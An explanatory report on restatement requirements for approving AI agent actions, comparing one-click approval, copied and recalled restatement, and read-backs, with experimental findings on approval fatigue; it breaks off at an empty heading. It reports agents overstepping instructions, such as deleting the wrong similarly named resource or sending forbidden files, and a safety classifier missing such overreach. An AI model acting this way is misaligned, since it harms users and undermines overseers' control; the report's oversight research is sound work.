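# Restatement requirements for human approval of AI agent actions

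## What does a restatement requirement ask of an approver?

A restatement requirement is a rule that a person must type, speak or select the substance of an AI system's proposed action in order to approve it. Clicking a button, the usual way to give approval, is not enough. Before the system may delete a file, send a payment or run a command, the person must give details such as which file, or how much money and to whom. The rule responds to a common complaint that people stop reading approval prompts. It borrows from aviation and the railways, where workers have long repeated critical information aloud. Stating what is about to happen is meant to help people notice when it is the wrong thing. Whether it does, and how much the extra effort burdens them, are empirical questions.

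### Agents and approval gates

An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, each of which had to meet four criteria. It had to make consequential decisions with little supervision. It had to pursue a high-level goal over several steps, which in practice meant at least three uses of a software tool without step-by-step instructions. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things, and had to cope with instructions that leave details out.

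Permission matters because an agent can have write access. A chatbot that recommends deleting the wrong database does no harm until somebody follows the advice, but an agent can delete it directly. Vague instructions increase the danger because the agent has to fill in whatever the user left unsaid.

An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person's permission before acting. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three stages. One set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another lets low-risk actions through, and the rest go to a human. Designers sort the actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong.

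Products differ in which agent actions need human approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a research platform where coding agents edit freely inside the user's workflow and data directories but wait for a yes or no before they write elsewhere in the home directory or submit a workflow. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it needs permission to edit files outside its workspace or use the network, and calls to outside apps always need approval if they are labeled "destructive".

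One-click approval is permission that a person gives with a single click or keypress, whatever the action contains. In a typical example from the documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer yes, yes without further prompts for commands of that kind, yes with a switch to automatic review, or no. Approving a command that deletes a folder of work takes the same effort as approving a harmless test run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts.

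### One deletion, four ways to approve it

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the database "orders-archive", an old copy that nobody needs. The agent looks through the server and instead proposes to delete "orders-active", the live database the business runs on. The names share their first eight characters and last three.

Real agents make this type of error. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

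With one-click approval, the screen shows something like "Delete database orders-active?" above two buttons. The user expects to see the right name, sees a name that looks about right, and clicks. A restatement requirement replaces the button with one of three tasks:

- **Typing.** The approver types the database's name into a box, and the software compares the text with the name in the agent's command.
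- **Speaking.** The approver says the name aloud, and the software transcribes it and makes the same comparison.
- **Selecting.** The approver picks the database from a list that contains "orders-active", "orders-archive" and perhaps a few others.

The deletion runs only if the approver's answer matches what the agent is about to do. Typing the answer takes the most keystrokes. Speaking it requires software that can tell "archive" from "active". Choosing from a list is quick, but the two similar names appear next to each other, so a careless approver can pick the wrong one.

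The approver must state the substance of the action. A prompt that makes the user type "confirm" or "DELETE" is not a restatement requirement, because the same word would approve any deletion. For deleting a database, the substance is clearly the database's name, and for a payment it is the payee and the amount. A forty-line script has no equally obvious short form, so the designer must first decide which part of it matters.

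### Copied and recalled restatement

The outcome in the example depends heavily on what the approver can see while answering.

Suppose the prompt reads, "The agent wants to delete orders-active. Type the name of the database to continue." The user reads the name above the box, types "orders-active" and presses Enter. The text matches, and the agent deletes the live database. This is a copied restatement, which the approver takes from the agent's proposal while it is on display. It can still save the database if the user stops halfway through the word, or types the name they had in mind without looking. But the software only compares the agent's value with a copy of it, so preventing the deletion depends on the user's attention.

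Now suppose the prompt hides the name: "The agent wants to delete a database. Which database do you want deleted?" The user types "orders-archive". The software compares this with the agent's target, "orders-active", finds a mismatch and stops. This is a recalled restatement, which the approver gives from their own intention or records without seeing the agent's value. The user only has to know which database they wanted deleted, because the software checks for the mismatch.

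Spoken and selected restatements can also be either copied or recalled. When an approver picks from a list, the restatement is copied if the agent's choice stays visible above the list, and recalled if it doesn't.

Restating a name from memory, unlike copying it from the prompt, requires the approver to already know it. A user who asked for "the old orders database" without naming it will have to look the name up. A user who only asked the agent to free some disk space may not have had a particular database in mind until the agent proposed one, and would find it nearly impossible to answer a prompt that hides the name.

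### Slips and mistakes

The agent in the example made an error when it chose the wrong database. The approver can then make a separate error, and psychologists who study human error have different names for two ways this can happen.

A slip is an error of execution, in which a person intends the right action but does or accepts a different one. For example, a user slips if they want to delete "orders-archive" but click "Approve" on a request to delete "orders-active".

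A mistake is an error of judgement, in which the intended action is itself wrong. For example, an agent proposes to delete "orders-archive", as the user instructed, and the user approves, wrongly believing that a backup exists. Typing the name, whether from the screen or from memory, would not have prevented this mistake, because the user's error was about the backup.

The distinction is not always clear. A user who has confused the two names wants the right database deleted but will still type "orders-active" from memory. For a gate that compares names, this is equivalent to a mistake, because the user intends the wrong name.

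### Where the idea comes from

Many computer users have already met a restatement requirement in the dialog that makes them type an item's name before deleting it. GitHub, where programmers store software projects in "repositories", has a well-known version. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, the user opens the repository's settings, scrolls to the "Danger Zone" section and clicks to delete. They click again to confirm that they want to delete the repository, read the warnings, and click to confirm that they understand the effects. Then they type the repository's name and click a final time.

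GitHub asks users to type the repository's name to "verify that you're deleting the correct repository". In the terms above, this step is meant to catch only slips about the target. A mistake would be about the consequences of deletion, which are covered by the warnings and the click that acknowledges them.

The parallel with agents is imperfect in two ways. On GitHub, the user chose the repository and went through its settings to reach the dialog, so the most likely mistake is having the wrong project open. With an agent, something other than the user has picked the target. Agent prompts are also more frequent. Few people delete repositories every day, but Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single coding task can set off dozens of approval prompts. People who tolerate a chore once a month may not tolerate it that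 often.

The idea also draws on read-backs in aviation and medicine, in which the receiver of a message repeats it to the sender, who checks it against what they meant. For example, a pilot repeats an assigned altitude to the air traffic controller, and a nurse reads a telephoned prescription back to the doctor.

Pointing and calling comes from the Japanese railways. A driver approaching a signal points at it and says its state aloud, such as "clear", and staff do the same with gauges and doors. The gesture and words are meant to keep the worker's attention on the object, so nobody else needs to be listening.

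### What agent products ask for today

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found approval gates in 15 of them. They also recorded what answers a user can give:

| Answers on offer | Examples | What the approver must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | One choice |
| Allow or deny, with the option to make the choice stick | Claude Code, Copilot CLI | One choice |
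| Approve, edit or reject | LangChain | One choice; edits are optional |
| Allow, warn, require step-up or deny | Cursor's administrator settings | Depends on the tier |
| Approve with comments | Devin, Microsoft Agent Framework | One choice; comments are optional |

They do not include restatement. In security, "step-up" usually means that users must prove their identity again, which establishes who is approving but not what they think they are approving. Editing is closer to restatement because it lets a user who notices "orders-active" correct it, but a user who misses it can still approve without changing anything.

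In the vendors' own documentation, too, approvers only have to answer yes or no. Claude Code lets a user add a comment when approving an action, but Anthropic explains that the agent receives the comment only after the action has run, so it can't work as a check. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its servers, advises them to show users exactly what an action will do, with every argument. Its sample screen for expense claims then offers "Approve" and "Reject" buttons. Cloudflare also supports forms that a user fills in during a pause, but they collect information that a tool lacks and don't test whether the user understands a proposed action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can pause before a function runs and pass the function's name and values to the customer's application, which AWS says is for "yes/no presentation to the user".

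Some developer kits let developers add a restatement requirement but don't supply one. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes an approval handler that accepts "y", "yes" or the value true by default. Developers can substitute their own test, but the documentation's example requires the user to type "confirm", which is longer than "y" but says nothing more about the action. Developers can also write their own question screen, which receives a description of the proposed action and returns the user's response. A developer could use it to ask for the database's name, though the documentation has no example of this.

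Claude Code's auto mode has the closest equivalent to a restatement requirement, and it works without a standing prompt. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. If it blocks an action, the user can clear the block by writing a message, but Anthropic specifies that the message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) doesn't clear the block unless the user also names a specific detail, such as the branch. If the classifier can't determine what a broad delete command would remove, the user can clear the block by naming the exact path.

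Auto mode also blocks the deletion of a stored resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. As written, that rule covers the running example. The user named "orders-archive" but the command would delete "orders-active", so the classifier should detect that the user did not request this deletion. In effect, the original request serves as a recalled restatement, and the user does not have to type anything extra.

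The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode is a looser check than a gate that compares two strings, because a model judges whether the user's words cover the action and can judge wrongly. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. The sample is small, and the classifier now runs on a newer model. Users can also bypass the wording rule by approving a blocked action from a list, or by leaving auto mode and answering an ordinary prompt.

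The survey by Wang and colleagues and the documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cloudflare and Strands Agents describe no agent product that routinely requires an approver to restate an action before it runs. One may exist elsewhere, and vendors often revise their approval screens. Meanwhile, the larger companies are moving towards asking users for approval less often. Claude Code now starts in auto mode in the terminal and VS Code, and OpenAI offers a setting that sends eligible approval requests to a reviewer agent, although by default they still go to the user.

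## How much do one-click approvals miss?

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), which argues for asking users less often, reports an experiment on one-click approval. Most of the 1,053 people in it approved a dangerous command that appeared among their ordinary permission prompts.

### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

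The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier judged the same commands and blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

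If either the people or the classifier could have vetoed a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People were less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed (5%) than those it blocked (15%).

Testers also got worse as they saw more prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

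### How far to trust the result

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The setting is a bigger concern because the testers were not working on their own projects. They had nothing to lose from a bad command, and some may have thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

Working developers do reason this way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers protecting their own code might therefore catch more than 13.6%.

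Other features of the study probably made the task easier than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. A request to delete "orders-active" instead of "orders-archive" looks much more routine. The testers' level of experience is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption.

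The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of that prompt at random. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, since they would get through 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation. So is learning, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

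In the August post, Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked safe commands, either in the experiment or in ordinary use. This is the most important missing number, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this experiment. Anthropic does report that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were correct. In its earlier engineering post, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. That rate makes indiscriminate blocking an unlikely explanation for the 89%, although it comes from an older version of the classifier and different users.

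Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and its post doesn't list the commands or provide data for others to reanalyze. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

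Anthropic's evidence from real work agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

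### Independent experiments

Two experiments from outside the agent companies measured the same kind of error, as well as how often people refused requests they should have allowed.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 55% of the requests that broke the instructions and 92% of the harmless ones.

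These volunteers took a median of 16 seconds per decision, too long for reflexive clicking. They missed bad requests partly because the prompt lacked information they needed. In the paper's main example, a user tells the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful reader of that prompt would have no reason to refuse. In two-thirds of the study's bad requests, the violation was recognizable only to someone who knew about earlier steps.

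Other groups of 20 saw more information. Adding the exact details of the action cut approvals of bad requests from 55% to 43%. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps cut them to 33%. A fourth display organized the same log around the consequences of the action, and approvals fell to 24%, though the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. All of these people still answered only yes or no, so a better display can prevent many errors without any restatement. But decisions with the two fullest displays took 33 to 39 seconds, participants rated them as much more demanding, and approvals of harmless requests fell slightly, to between 86% and 88%.

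In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 60% of this overreach and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

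Approval rates varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. Many people may find an unrequested phone call helpful, so not every approval of overreach is an oversight. Participants blocked about 68% of the other overreaching actions.

Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle particular actions. One group of 35 then set standing rules, and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time. When it later asked about overreach that a participant had said it should never attempt, the participant approved 24 times out of 56. This is harder to explain as a matter of taste than the previous finding. Some participants may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context, but their approvals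 did not reliably reflect what they had said they wanted minutes before.

| Experiment | People answering prompts | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Harmless or required requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 34 adults outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |

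The rarity of bad requests in Anthropic's test is a likely reason for the gap between its result and the others. People who meet a bad request every second or third time have reason to keep looking, and Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare. The experiments also differ in participants, tasks and definitions of a bad request, so the table can't isolate the effect of rarity. Anthropic's testers faced a more realistic mix, with one dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones. None of the three experiments measured how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

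### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users, outside the experiment, approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post. The company takes such a high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone isn't proof of that, because most prompts are for harmless actions that users should approve.

Suppose one prompt in 200 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses only that one, approves 99.5% of prompts, while someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. These rates are only half a percentage point apart, and both are higher than the 97% for Claude Code's actual users. When danger is rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often people turn down harmless requests, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way. Measuring attention requires prompts whose right answer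 is known, so the swapped command is much better evidence than the approval rate.

Users treat plans differently from command prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse some of the agent's requests. But plans differ from command prompts in several ways, and Anthropic's figures do not separate the effects of those differences.

Plans come up less often, but Yan's experiment offers little evidence that fewer prompts leave people with more patience for each one, at least over a short session. In a third group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through automatically and showed participants only the other ten, including all the overreach. They blocked 54% of it, no better than the 60% among people who answered all 18 prompts. Both groups saw few prompts, though, compared with the dozens that a coding session can produce.

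Plans also contain more information. A plan usually explains an approach in ordinary language, while a command prompt may show one line of code. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused more bad requests as the display gave them more to judge, which fits this explanation well. Timing may also help, because a plan arrives before the work begins, when the user has a reason to stop and read, whereas a command prompt interrupts whatever they have moved on to.

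Finally, a plan may contain more to disagree with. Two good programmers can want different designs for the same feature but will seldom disagree about whether to run the tests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users can spot a misunderstanding or a bad approach in a plan, so we would expect them to reject many plans even if they read plans and prompts with equal care. The 39% rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that a richer prompt would make people catch dangerous commands.

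### What developers report, and what they do

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, the figure was 70%, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more freely.

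In the study by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Yet 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that many people save their attention for the prompts that seem to matter.

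That strategy only works if people recognize the prompts that matter, and Anthropic's testers mostly did not stop even a clearly dangerous one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily identified the faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects while remaining highly confident. They were judging finished code, not permission prompts, but a dangerous command awaiting approval is also an error that has not yet caused a visible failure.

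Watching the agent directly can help. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents operating websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. Supervising also narrowed their attention to the agent's path, and they noticed less of the surrounding page.

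Over longer periods, the best field evidence comes from code review, where a person reads an agent's finished changes before accepting them into a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 such reviews. The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. However, agents may have started writing better code, which would justify approving more of it with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and could not rule this out.

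## How can restating an action expose an error?

A restatement requirement can help in four ways. It can slow the approver down, make them read the proposal, make them recall what they wanted, or give another person or a program a value to compare with the agent's. One prompt may do several of these at once, but they fail under different conditions. For example, a pause doesn't help if the approver isn't paying attention, but software that compares the two values can still stop a deletion that the same approver would have let through.

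### A pause

Typing takes longer than clicking. Entering the 13-character name "orders-active" takes about four seconds at 40 words a minute. In that time, the user may remember that the old database had a different name. A designer could create the same delay by keeping the "Approve" button inactive for four seconds.

The delay helps most when the user already knows that "orders-active" is wrong and is about to press the wrong button out of habit, because it gives them time to stop. But the user in the running example expects the name to be right and has no reason to spend the four seconds thinking about it. Extra time also can't supply missing information. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a conventional prompt took far longer than four seconds and still approved more than half of the bad requests.

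### Forced reading

To copy "orders-active" from the screen, the user has to look at the name long enough to reproduce it, which a click doesn't require. If they meant "orders-archive", they may notice the error when they type "ct" instead of "rch".

However, a user can copy text accurately without judging the action it describes. They can retype "orders-active" a few letters at a time without asking whether they want that database deleted, and if the box accepts pasted text, they don't need to read the name at all. With enough repetition, retyping may also become as automatic as clicking, a risk that researchers have studied in security dialogs.

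People can also mistake what they expected for what they were told. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) analyzed 386 reports that pilots, controllers and others had sent to a US aviation safety database. One of the most common contributing factors was pilots accepting the instruction they expected instead of the one the controller gave. An approver who expects "orders-archive" could misread the screen in the same way. If they then type the name they expected, it won't match the agent's target, and the gate will block the database deletion.

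Careful reading can't reveal what a prompt leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run. A user could retype the command exactly and still not know which files it would change.

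In such cases, the designer would do better to have the user restate the effect, such as which folder the script will empty. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that showing people an action's effects in advance would lead them to review requests more closely and make better decisions, but leave this for later research to test.

### Recall of one's own intention

A gate can also require the user to state what they want before it shows what the agent proposes. To answer "Which database do you want deleted?", the user has to recall the name "orders-archive". Suppose the gate then shows "orders-active" above an ordinary "Approve" button, without comparing the two names itself. The user should notice the error more easily because they have just typed a different name, but they could still miss it.

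Restatement is more likely to expose an error if the user types the name before seeing the agent's suggestion, because recognizing a name is easier than recalling it. A user who vaguely remembers a database called "orders-something" may see "orders-active" and feel sure that it's the right one. Given an empty box, the same user would have to look the name up. This is annoying, but it makes them check their own records instead of relying on the agent's suggestion.

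A designer can also have the user state the task's goal and scope before the agent begins, when there is no proposal to influence the answer. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope at the start, as well as asking for approval of individual actions. A gate could store an answer such as "delete orders-archive and no other database", then check each later deletion against it without asking again.

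A user who only wants some disk space freed can't name a target in advance, but they could still set limits such as "only databases that nobody has used for a year".

### Comparison by someone or something else

An agent might be about to delete the database "orders-active" when the user wants to delete "orders-archive". If the user types the intended name from memory, the software can detect the mismatch and block the deletion, even if the user is tired or distracted and suspects nothing. Copying the name of the agent's target wouldn't expose the error, because the copied name would match even if the agent had chosen the payroll database.

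Restating an action can expose an error if the user gets the restated value independently of the agent, and the user doesn't have to rely on memory to do so. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice for $1,590 and proposes to pay $1,950. A clerk who copies the amount from the original invoice will expose the error, but copying it from the agent's summary probably won't, because the summary may repeat the misreading.

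The designer also has to decide how closely the answer must match. An exact comparison will reject a correct answer that contains a typing error. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's July 2025 guidelines on digital identity, allows password systems to forgive small errors such as extra spaces at the beginning or end. A gate could safely do the same. Forgiving two wrong letters would be disastrous in the running example, because dropping the "r" from "archive" and changing the "h" to a "t" turns "orders-archive" into "orders-active".

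### A small model of what each design catches

Suppose an agent proposes the wrong target 100 times, and each time the user had a different target in mind. For a copied restatement, the share of these errors that the gate catches is:

P(reads) × P(notices, having read) × P(stops, having noticed)

The approver must read the name, realize that it is wrong and then refuse. Someone who notices an unfamiliar name may still approve the action because they assume the agent is right. The same steps apply to one-click approval, though presumably fewer people will read the name.

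When an approver restates a value from memory, the share of errors caught equals the share of cases in which the approver independently knows the right value and enters it correctly. The approver's chance of noticing the error doesn't affect this share because the software detects the mismatch.

The following numbers are invented to show how the formulas behave:

| | Calculation | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
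| One-click approval | 40% read × 50% notice × 90% stop | 18% |
| Copied restatement | 70% read × 50% notice × 90% stop | 31.5% |
| Recalled restatement | 80% hold the right value × 95% enter it correctly | 76% |

Copying helps here by getting more people to read the name. But if every user read it and the other two numbers stayed the same, the gate would still catch only 45% of the errors. To catch more, a designer would have to make the error easier to notice or easier to act on.

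Even the 31.5% may be too high, since it is correct only if people whom the gate forces to read are as alert as those who would have read anyway. If only 20% of the extra readers notice the error, compared with 50% of the willing ones, the share of errors caught falls to about 23%, not far above the 18% for a click.

The figure for recall is also open to doubt because it assumes that 80% of users know the right value. That might be realistic when a user has just asked the agent to delete a particular database. If the user asked it to tidy up a server, 30% might be closer, and recall would then catch 28.5% of errors, slightly less than copying.

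The formula for recall also leaves out typing errors and users who override the check. A typing error such as "orders-archve" doesn't match "orders-active" either, so the gate would block the wrong deletion by luck. The formula therefore slightly underestimates recall, although the same error would also hold up a correct deletion. Overrides have the opposite effect on recall. If the gate reports a mismatch, reveals the agent's target and allows another attempt, the user can copy what it shows. If one user in ten did so, recall would fall from 76% to about 68%. A safer gate would cancel the action and make the agent propose it again.

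Real values for these probabilities have to come from experiments, such as the hospital trials in which clinicians had to re-enter a patient's details before placing an order.

### Comparing codes on two devices

Computer security researchers have tested several of these designs on a different problem. When two phones connect wirelessly for the first time, an attacker may secretly place a third device between them. To detect this, each phone calculates a short code from the information it has received. If the codes differ, the connection isn't safe. The phones can't send each other the codes over the same wireless link, because the attacker could alter them. A person therefore has to compare the codes by eye or type one phone's code into the other.

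Uzun, Karvonen and Asokan (2007), in *Usability Analysis of Secure Pairing Method*, compared several ways of doing this. The dangerous error was to accept a connection when the codes did not match. The first round, with 40 people, produced these results:

| What the user did | Dangerous errors | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Compared two codes and clicked | 20% | 8 of 40 |
| Selected the matching code | 12.5% | 5 of 40 |
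| Copied the code and then confirmed | 10% | 4 of 40 |
| Entered a value and left the comparison to the devices | Impossible by design | None |

The ranking fits the model, since selecting and copying both require more attention than clicking. But the best and worst of the three measured results differ by only four people. With samples this small, the true error rate could plausibly be about 10% to 35% for comparing and clicking, and about 4% to 23% for copying. These ranges overlap too much for the experiment to establish that copying is safer.

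The result in the last row follows from the design, so no sample was needed to show it. When the devices make the comparison and act on it, a careless user can cause a connection to fail but can't approve a mismatch. The people who copied a code still had to confirm afterwards, so they could approve something they shouldn't have. For an agent, this suggests that a mismatch should stop the deletion, without offering a "Continue anyway" button.

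Copying between phones also differs from copying an agent's proposal. The two codes come from separate devices, so they may not match, whereas a user who copies "orders-active" from the agent's own prompt has only one source. The pairing task is more like that of the clerk who copies an amount from the original invoice, so its results offer little reassurance to a designer whose prompt displays the answer.

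Typing a code did not necessarily make pairing slower. In *Secure and Usable Out-Of-Band Channels for Ad Hoc Mobile Device Interactions*, Kainda, Flechais and Roscoe (2010) cite times from the earlier experiment of 16.4 seconds, apparently for comparing codes, and 13 seconds for copying them by typing. They also write that comparing was the fastest method in past studies, which is hard to reconcile with those times. The safest reading is that both methods took roughly 15 seconds.

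### Using a decoy to make people look

Kainda and colleagues wanted to keep the convenience of comparing codes but prevent users from approving without looking. In one of their methods, the phone shows a real code and a decoy, one after the other in random order. For each, the user says whether it matches the code on the other phone. The connection succeeds only if the user accepts the real code and rejects the decoy, so someone who answers "yes" both times will fail.

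In the other method, one phone displays a numbered list of words. The second phone shows two of those words, one at a time, and the user types the number of each. The user types only two digits, but has to find both words in the list to know which digits to type.

Kainda and colleagues tested both methods on 28 people. The decoy method took 13.4 seconds on average, and 7% of attempts failed for reasons unrelated to security. The word method took 12.7 seconds, and 3.6% of attempts failed for such reasons. More people preferred the words (57%) than the decoy (25%), and two participants with dyslexia were concerned about comparing digits. The researchers did not simulate attacks, so their claim that the methods resist security failures is based on the design, not on measured errors.

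An approval gate could also use a decoy. It might show two database names in random order, each with the question "Did you want this one deleted?" If the decoy were "payroll", the user might reject it at once and still accept the agent's mistaken target, "orders-active", because the name looks about right. The decoy would have made them read the names without helping them notice the error.

A better decoy would be the existing database whose name most resembles the agent's target. In the example, that would be "orders-archive", the one the user wanted. Seeing both names should make the difference much more obvious, and a user who accepts "orders-archive" and rejects "orders-active" will stop the deletion. But a user who knows that exactly one name is the agent's target and guesses still has an even chance of letting the deletion run.

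### Read-back between pilots and controllers

In an aviation read-back, someone who knows the intended value checks the restatement. Suppose an air traffic controller tells a pilot to descend to 5,000 feet, but the pilot hears 9,000 and reads back "nine thousand". The pilot can't detect the error, because the read-back matches what they think they heard, but the controller can, because they know which altitude they assigned. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) quotes US rules that require controllers to "ensure that items read back are correct".

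A user who instructs an agent is like an air traffic controller, who knows what the instruction meant, and the agent is like the pilot who received it and will carry it out. The prompt "Delete database orders-active?" is therefore already a read-back of the user's instruction. A user who clicks "Approve" without noticing that the name is wrong has made what aviation researchers call a hearback error, which is a controller's failure to correct a wrong read-back.

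A copied restatement adds little to this exchange. It is like requiring a controller who hears "nine thousand" to repeat "nine thousand" before the pilot can descend. Repeating it might help the controller notice the error. A recalled restatement is more like having the controller repeat the original instruction, "five thousand", while a machine compares it with what the pilot said.

Estimates of how often controllers miss wrong read-backs vary widely. Chen and colleagues reviewed studies from the 1990s in which pilots made errors in no more than 1% of read-backs and controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected. A later study of controllers who handle planes near airports found errors in 6% of read-backs, 92% of them uncorrected, but it used different methods, which may explain the gap. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), a paper on speech recognition for air traffic control, cites research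 in which controllers of planes at cruising altitude detected up to 90% of errors. These rates cannot be applied to software approvals, but they show that people can know the right value, hear the wrong one and still miss the difference, so there is a case for having a machine make the comparison.

Cardosi and colleagues also found errors that a correct read-back had failed to expose. In 18% of the communication errors they analyzed, the controller either missed their own error in a pilot's accurate read-back or failed to correct a pilot who announced a wrong intention. Reporting was voluntary, so this percentage doesn't measure how often such errors happen in the air. Similarly, if a user confuses the two names in the original request to an agent, a gate that compares names can't detect the error.

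Cardosi and colleagues recommend that controllers check each read-back against their written notes on the flight, so they don't rely only on their memory of what they just said. They also recommend that pilots say what a number refers to. "Climbing to 230" identifies an altitude, but "Roger, 230" could also refer to a heading or a speed. Similarly, a gate should ask the user to state the action along with the target. If the user stated "Delete orders-archive," the mismatch would expose an agent that was about to overwrite that database instead.

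### Matching meaning as well as text

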